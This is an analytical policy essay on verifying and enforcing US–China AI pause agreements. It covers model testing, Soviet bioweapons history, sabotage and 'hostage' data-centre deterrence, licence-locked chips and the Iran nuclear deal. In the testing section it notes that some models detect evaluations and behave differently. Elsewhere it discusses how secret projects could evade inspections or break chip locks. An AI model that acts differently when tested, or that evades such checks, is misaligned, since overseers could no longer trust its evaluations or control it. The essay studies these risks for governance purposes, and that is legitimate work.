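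The main advantage for verification is the number of people looking. A government that misused a declared data centre could study the habits of a small team of auditors, but it could not predict what thousands of outside researchers would look for. Firms would also have less reason to pursue dangerous methods, because competitors would see any discovery immediately.

Outsiders currently see very little. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes assessing the risks at four leading American companies. METR had to justify each question in advance, lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. The process didn't allow open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". With full transparency, outsiders could enforce even a vaguely worded rule, because they could see whether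 a firm was violating its spirit.

The companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and Washington would lose much of its lead. As an earlier section showed, once two countries are level, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. Publication would also help every hidden project. The AI Futures Project compares its proposal with two stricter ones. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors from both countries would work inside a guarded site and release only approved reports. Under "algorithmic security", they could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. The project very roughly estimates that 67 per cent of new methods would leak under full transparency, 47 per cent under the filtered version and 14 per cent under the strictest.

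Suppose the open laboratories become ten times as efficient each year, and a hidden project improves only through leaks. If those percentages are shares of progress on a logarithmic scale, the project's 0.1 per cent of compute would be as effective as today's total after about four and a half years under full transparency, six and a half under the filtered version and 21 under the strictest.

The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and it wants governments to prevent anyone from developing the most dangerous methods. That is a reasonable view of how to govern AI, but it doesn't explain how to catch a government that cheats, since a government can publish a million experiments and still hide others. Two governments that mainly fear each other's secret projects would probably do better with filtered transparency,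 which still lets each see the other's declared research.

### What a rival can learn by testing a model

Governments could also test each other's finished models, which would expose less than opening up the research. A test can show that a model is able to do something, such as break into a protected network, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model is unable to, because a better prompt or a little more training might bring out an ability the testers missed. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Scher concludes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

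Testing could still help during a pause, when models should not be improving. A sudden improvement would suggest that someone had continued forbidden research or training. This would be a reason to investigate but not proof, because developers can't predict capabilities well enough. The method also depends on the rival submitting its best model, which a government with a secret programme would not do.

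Even if a submission looks honest, inspectors have to establish that the rival uses the model they tested. British inspectors of Huawei's equipment had the same trouble matching the code they read to the products in use. Recomputing a sample of a data centre's work, as described in the previous section, could show whether the tested file had produced that work. This check would cover declared data centres but not a server in an army bunker. The owner could also retrain the model the day after the test. Scher's closest precedent for making chips run only approved models is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

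Nuclear inspectors had an easier task, because warheads emit neutrons whatever their owner wants and scientists on both sides agreed on what the neutron readings meant. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used radiation detectors to tell them apart.

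AI has no comparable measurement. An inspector with full access to a model could read all of its parameters and still not know whether it could design a weapon. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability methods can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. The closest equivalent to a neutron count is the amount of compute used in training, which measures effort rather than danger and becomes less informative as training methods improve.

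### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that are small, easy to hide and closely related to legitimate work. It came into force in 1975 with no inspections. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet leadership had already begun to cheat. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, recounts how it created Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974 to develop biological weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology. Biopreparat grew to 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, and civilian work never much exceeded 15 per cent of activity at any site. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet leaders thought that would be foolish and did not believe it had happened. Without inspections, Washington had no good way to convince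 them.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but some allies and independent experts thought the evidence was weak, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, and several American scientists found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

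Some of those scientists finally reached the city in 1992. Their team interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that most had been in a strip about four kilometres long, running downwind from the laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages further along that line, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, just before the first people fell ill. The evidence was conclusive, but it came 15 years after the leak. By then, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

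The West learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. His defection shows how much one witness can reveal, but such witnesses are too rare to rely on. Even if Biopreparat had employed only 10,000 people on average over its first 15 years, that is one decisive defection in 150,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of exposure each year. The true chance is probably higher, because a Chinese engineer today can travel far more easily than a Soviet biologist could, but it would have to be a hundred times higher to reach even 30 per cent.

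Pasechnik's information led to inspections. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes them from the viewpoint of David Kelly, a British inspector who took part. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations that gave the hosts time to clean up. At one institute, officials closed off laboratories by claiming a quarantine. At another, technicians admitted to working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said some milling machines were for grinding salt.

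In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a more formal system. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia would allow unlimited access to non-military biological sites at any time and discuss visits to military ones. In 1993 and 1994 inspectors returned to one of the four institutes and visited three new civilian sites, where they found test chambers and hardened buildings for large-scale production. But Russia defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the inspectors could not enter suspicious buildings next door that belonged to another organisation. They never got into the military sites. The talks stopped, and nobody answered the last message, a Russian letter of April 1996.

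The inspections also angered the drug industry in the United States. Russia had insisted on return visits, including two to Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks this anger was one reason the United States rejected a plan in 2001 to add inspections to the convention. Negotiations on the plan ended that year. UNIDIR's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022) records that they failed to produce a system that could give countries confidence in one another's compliance.

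### Which parts of that history apply to AI

A Chinese or American government that wanted to cheat could copy the Soviet method almost exactly. An AI company offers better cover than a vaccine plant because the same staff and equipment can do legal and forbidden work in the same week. A serious accident might reveal a secret project, as one nearly did in Sverdlovsk, but the government could seize the records and offer an innocent explanation. Investigators of an AI accident might have no equivalent of the wind data used at Sverdlovsk, only computer logs that someone could have altered.

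The biggest advantage of overseeing AI rather than biological weapons is that AI depends on chips. Laboratories all over the world have equipment that can grow anthrax, but very few factories make advanced AI chips. A secret AI programme is also not worth much until it catches up with a competitor that is still advancing or has only recently stopped, whereas an anthrax bomb is dangerous even if the enemy has a better one.

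AI is the harder case because there may be less time to discover a violation. The Soviet programme ran for well over a decade without shifting the balance of power, because both sides had nuclear weapons, so the United States could tolerate finding out late. Based on the response windows estimated earlier, a government might have less than a year with AI.

A treaty can also define a compute cap more clearly than a research ban. The Biological Weapons Convention allows dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, so inspectors had to judge what a fermenter or test chamber was for. A cap on training compute limits a quantity, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge its purpose. Under a research ban they would, since the same experiment may help to make a model safer or more capable. Governments should therefore expect a compute cap to work more like a limit on missiles and a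 research ban more like the convention. If they want both a cap and a ban, they should settle access to military sites and the boundaries of every inspected site before signing. The Americans and British left both questions for later, and Russia then got its way on both.

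## Answering a breach

In his 1961 essay on arms control, *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a potential violator fears the consequences of being caught more than being caught itself. If it expects its rival to protest and then do nothing, even excellent inspectors will not deter it.

With the payoffs used earlier, a breach is not worth attempting if the rival is at least 32 per cent likely to find it in time and respond. If inspectors are sure to find the breach in time, a 32 per cent chance of a response is enough. If they would find only half of breaches in time, the chance of a response to those they find has to be at least 64 per cent.

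### Whether the victim would really restart

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if the other side believes that the government making it would want to carry it out when the time came, or would have no choice. The few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet invasion. But an invasion would have killed many of them, and a president could hardly have stayed out of the war after that.

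During an AI pause, the obvious threat is to restart development. Gan works out when a government that has just discovered a breach would actually do so. Restarting is better than waiting if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the value of the control that the country recovers by restarting. Z is the value of full control, χ is the share the country expects from a race, and 1 − p₂ is the chance of surviving a race between two countries. The right side is the extra cost of development, c − d, plus the added risk to the country's survival, which it values at Y. The risk of catastrophe is p₁ if only the cheat advances and p₂ if both countries race. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the country would restart.

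If the risk of catastrophe in a race is 60 per cent instead of 40, the control recovered falls to 0.8 and the added cost and risk rise to 1.0, so the victim would rather let the cheat go ahead. With the other values unchanged, the threat stops being believable once the risk passes about 53 per cent. Warnings about a race may therefore persuade governments to sign an agreement but also make it harder to enforce. This matters less if the rival is equally afraid of advancing alone, because it then has little reason to cheat, and more if the rival trusts its own engineers to prevent a catastrophe.

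The threat is also weak if the victim expects to do badly in the race. In the example, the threat works only if the victim expects at least a third of the control. A follower that expected a fifth would recover only 0.48 by restarting, so Beijing might need another way to answer an American breach. Washington could be in the same position if it discovered a Chinese breach only after losing its lead.

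Abandoning the whole agreement is too drastic a response to a minor breach, and few governments would do it because a firm exceeded a training cap by a tenth. The agreement could instead let the other side exceed the cap by the same amount. This threat is easy to believe because the other side gains from carrying it out, but repeated breaches and matching responses would gradually weaken the cap.

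### Restarting, sanctions and sabotage

The table compares the main responses to a serious breach. The last two are possible only if the governments prepare for them in advance.

| Response | Time to take effect | Cost to the side responding | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart development | Weeks, if staff and chips are ready | Loses the safety benefits of the pause | Low at first, higher as the race continues |
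| Stop supplying chips | A day for rented chips, months for sales | Lost sales and probable retaliation | Low |
| Wider trade sanctions | Weeks to years | Shortages and higher prices at home | Low to moderate |
| Sabotage by cyberattack | Hours, after long preparation | Reveals how the attackers got in | Moderate |
| Bomb data centres at home | Hours | Whatever the other side destroys in return | Very high |
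| Switch off the rival's chips | Until their current permission expires | The rival will probably do the same | Low to moderate |
| Destroy data centres held as hostages | Hours to days | Probably the loss of its own | High |

Stopping chip sales to a country that breaks the agreement doesn't remove the chips it already has. In Gan's model, even halving the growth of the follower's research capacity from the start of a pause adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time. A ban that began after inspectors found a breach would achieve less. An American government that already withholds its best chips from China also has fewer sales left to stop, so its threat of a ban is weaker.

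Other trade measures can hurt faster if the target has no stockpile. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within two months, Ford and other carmakers had paused some production. But a government planning a breach could stockpile whatever it expected to lose.

A state could also answer a breach by sabotaging the forbidden project itself. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that states would use sabotage to stop a rival from gaining dominance through superintelligence. The methods might range from quietly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. They called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike nuclear retaliation, the sabotage is pre-emptive, meant to stop the rival's project before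 it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the threat can therefore deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and an attempt uses resources worth 10. If failure brings no other penalty, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works at least 90 per cent of the time. Experience suggests that sabotage won't work that often. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them.

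Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful if it pushed the rival towards less dangerous methods, or forced it to spend money on protection instead of research. That is plausible, but either effect would achieve much less than preventing a breach.

Critics also doubt that states would know when to act. David Abecassis argues that once AI systems did all their own research, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise red line, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would trigger retaliation. Their argument about speed is the weaker of the two, because states would have less time if chips accumulated during a pause. A reciprocal agreement would help with the red line, since both governments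 would know from a written cap which training runs are forbidden.

Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state might misjudge its rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence, and want governments to reduce it through inspections and increasingly serious warnings. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM*, a post on LessWrong, calls the framework unrealistic. It argues that the race increases the incentive to strike first, and recommends making AI systems harder to disable. Better protection would make a surprise attack less tempting, but would also make a breach harder to answer by force. An agreement that relied on sabotage would therefore have to limit how well each side could defend its own data centres.

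### Data centres as hostages

Medieval rulers sometimes exchanged hostages, often their own sons, to guarantee a treaty. Plan A proposes a similar guarantee, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them.

In the AI Futures Project's example, American firms build in Mongolia, which borders China, and Chinese firms build in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each government could send troops to seize the other's sites. Daniel Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands. He told 80,000 Hours that this would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing in northern Virginia.

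Kokotajlo wants the response to seriously harm the country that uses it. Otherwise a government might threaten the other's data centres over a tariff. He gives the example of a Chinese firm developing a way for AI to learn continuously on the job, which might defeat existing safety methods. If Washington were worried but not terrified, it would complain or impose tariffs. It would destroy China's data centres only if it feared something worse than losing its own.

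Plan A needs the victim of a breach to destroy the cheat's data centres. Tom Davidson argues in his Forethought essay that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace by stopping countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A the same fear would stop the victim from enforcing the agreement.

The threat becomes less believable as the victim relies more on AI. Suppose a successful breach would do the victim 100 units of harm and losing its own data centres would do it 20. It should act if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the breach will succeed. If the cheat has probably copied its best models elsewhere, so that destroying the data centres would prevent only half of the harm from the breach, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. If AI has also become so important that losing its data centres would do the victim 60 units of harm, acting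 would not be justified even if the breach were certain to succeed. Plan A expects the economy to become dependent on AI quickly, so the threat would soon weaken. Davidson adds that the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could soon rebuild.

Kokotajlo admits that a government might break the agreement because it expects the other side not to carry out its threat. He imagines a new American president who believes that AI firms have found a safe route to superintelligence. Other countries are unsure, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. He still prefers this to an unrestrained race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare, and other governments would hold back only if they thought the risk was fairly low, though they might be wrong.

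The hostages are also unequal. Plan A would bring China close to the United States in compute. But Davidson notes that each country would also keep chips in protected storage in proportion to what it had before the deal, when the United States was far ahead. If both governments destroyed everything they could, China would fall much further behind. China would therefore be reluctant to answer an American breach, and the United States might even find it useful to accuse China of one.

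An unrelated crisis, such as a naval collision, could put the data centres at risk. If each side is sure it can destroy the other's data centres whatever happens, neither gains by striking first. But a government that could fly in troops to defend its own sites, or disable the rival's nearby forces, would gain a lot by moving early. Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. Friedman doubts that vulnerability brings stability, and warns that it could instead encourage pre-emption or seizure. He also objects to treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with interests of their own. Kokotajlo accepts that the hosts would gain power over the chips, which he thinks is one reason some of them would volunteer. The hosts would also become targets. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates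 and Bahrain in March 2026, although neither country had started the war.

The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of American forces and others within reach of Chinese forces. As Davidson points out, the United States would then need China's help to stop a European breach.

False alarms are the worst problem for an irreversible response. Suppose a breach occurs in 1 per cent of quarters, and monitoring catches 90 per cent of breaches but also wrongly reports one in 1 per cent of the quarters without a breach. Slightly more than half of all alarms would then be false. A government that destroyed data centres at the first alarm would punish an innocent rival more often than not, and the rival would respond in kind.

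Waiting for better evidence reduces that risk, but it gives a government that really is cheating time to finish. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval once they detected a violation. This would remove the delay, but it would break the promise to keep humans in charge of major military operations, which Bessent says Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen. It would also leave nobody to catch a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the report was mistaken. *AI 2040*, a critique posted on an online forum, argues that Plan A describes in detail how each side could destroy the other's compute but includes no decision procedures. At a minimum, the two governments would need to agree on who examines an alarm, how long they have and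 what happens if they disagree.

### Chips that need both governments' consent

A less violent kind of hostage is a chip that stops working unless the rival regularly sends it a code. Plan A would use such chips alongside the foreign data centres. If China suspected a breach, it could stop sending codes to American chips, and the United States could do the same to Chinese chips. If the suspicion turned out to be wrong, both could resume sending codes.

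*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how such a system might work. A second processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and decide what the chip may run. In the simplest version, the processor needs an operating licence, a signed code that expires after a set time.

A shorter licence makes the response faster. With a 30-day licence, chips could keep running for up to 30 days after the rival stopped renewing them. That would be too slow if, as in Davidson's figures for 2033, chips had built up during the pause and the cheat needed only two weeks to reach superintelligence. With a one-day licence, though, a damaged cable or a software fault could shut down a country's AI services by the next morning. The agreement could reduce this danger by always letting chips run approved models, an option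 Aarne and Petrie describe. Hospitals and banks would then keep their AI services while training stopped. The threat to withhold a licence would also be more credible, because carrying it out would do less damage.

Negotiators would have to choose which governments' codes a chip needs to run. If it needs codes from both governments, either can stop it, including for reasons unrelated to AI. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a code from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them withheld their codes. This protects against abuse, but it would not work between two countries alone, because a country that cheated could license its own chips.

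In a more ambitious version, the chips themselves enforce a set of rules, for instance by blocking the training of any model above the cap. Nobody could change the rules without the other signatories' approval. The rules would still apply to a chip smuggled into a secret data centre, so the agreement would depend less on finding such sites.

The main danger is that one government secretly learns to break the lock on its chips. Its chips would then be unrestricted while its rival's were still restricted, and the rival might need a long time to unlock them. Under an agreement based only on inspections, the rival could restart as soon as it found the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based only on inspections would probably be more stable.

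They also estimate how high governments would need to believe the risk of catastrophe is. If winning a race is worth at most one and a half times as much as keeping the current balance of power, and cheating first gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, a risk of about 10 per cent could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. The required risk depends heavily on the advantage from cheating first. In a simple version where defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, it is 11 per cent when the chance of winning is 75 per cent, but would be 30 per cent if a secret way round the lock raised that chance to 95 per cent.

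Locked chips would be the better choice if a few hours of open cheating could decide the race, because people could not respond in time. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find this scenario plausible.

In a crisis, these chips are much safer than hostage data centres. A government that switched off its rival's chips first would soon lose its own, and nobody would need to cross a border. Getting both sides to install them would be difficult. China questioned Nvidia over a suspected kill switch in the H20, and an American president would have to justify letting Beijing turn off chips in Texas. Chips sold before the agreement would have no lock, and a country with its own factories could start making unrestricted ones, though this would be slow enough for others to notice.

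### Leaving without cheating

A government that no longer wants an agreement may prefer to leave openly, which at least gives the other side some warning. Finke surveyed the exit terms of nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements. None of the agreements specified when its purpose would be complete and its restrictions could end. The exit terms mainly covered what happens when a member wants to leave early.

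Most of these treaties require members to give notice before withdrawing. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required six. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires a year, and a member that is at war when the year ends must stay until the war is over. Finke recommends four months for AI, which would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

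A four-month notice period may offer less protection than it appears to. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating two years into a pause needs 5.7 months to catch up. If it began secretly two months before giving notice and continued through the notice period, it would catch up just before it was legally free to leave. The agreement should therefore keep inspectors in place until the last day and let the other side start preparing as soon as it receives notice. If the departing country breaks the agreement during the notice period, the other side shouldn't have to wait for it to end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a treaty between two countries lets the injured country suspend or end the treaty.

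Many arms treaties let a member leave only if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but in practice the member decides for itself whether they have. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the following year, saying it stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, and many members still don't recognise its departure. Under an AI agreement, the extraordinary event could be a third country's new data centre or a suspected breach that inspectors could not confirm. Having to name the event would at least give the other government a chance to respond.

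Finke would combine the four months' notice with a five-year term. During the term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

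As a fixed term nears its end, firms that expect the limits to lapse will prepare to race, and the threat to end cooperation deters less because cooperation is about to end anyway. Five years is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's basic example.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The negotiators designed the deal around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated this at two or three months. They wanted to extend it to at least a year, so that other governments could detect a breach and respond with sanctions or force.

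To achieve this, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, in gas form, and to enrich it to at most 3.67 per cent. Power stations use roughly that grade, while weapons need about 90 per cent. The limits expired in stages, and President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. A pause in AI would face the same problem much sooner if compute kept growing.

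The inspections under the Iran nuclear deal worked. By May 2018 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reported ten times that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran had twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and had sent the surplus abroad. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States that month and restored American sanctions. He objected that parts of the deal would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or allied militias. No notice period applied, because the deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty.

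Trump announced this breach on television, so detecting it required no inspectors, but Iran struggled to answer it. Its oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million within roughly a year. European governments opposed the sanctions, but their companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the American market. Britain, France and Germany set up a special channel for trade with Iran, which completed only one transaction.

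Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began exceeding them in steps that it said it could reverse. It passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019, enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and reached 60 per cent that April. It also restricted inspections. By 2024 American officials put breakout time at a week or two. These steps put pressure on Washington but also made Iran a target. In June 2025, when it had about 440 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for the uranium.

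The other powers had an unusually strong answer to an Iranian breach. Any remaining party could complain to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because a veto could only block that vote, Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule in late September, but the three governments had taken six years to decide to act. Russia and China then refused to recognise the result.

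The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a ceasefire followed in April. Both the 2025 and 2026 attacks began while American and Iranian negotiators were preparing for further talks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites the Iran deal, which barely lasted two years, as a reason why an AI agreement should achieve its aims within a decade or two, before it falls apart.

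Iran was in a weak position partly because the two sides had made different kinds of promises. Before it received most of its sanctions relief, Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled a reactor's core with concrete. The United States had suspended sanctions, which a president could reimpose with a signature. Only Iran's promises needed inspectors, so years of perfect inspection reports gave Iran no evidence about whether the United States would keep its own promises.

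An AI agreement could repeat this if Beijing opened its laboratories to inspectors in exchange for American chips. Washington could stop the shipments the next day, but Beijing couldn't take back what the inspectors had learned. Beijing has more ways to retaliate than Tehran did, including its control of rare earths, but it should still trade access for chips in small instalments. Washington should want small instalments too, because Beijing could expel the inspectors and keep the chips it had bought.
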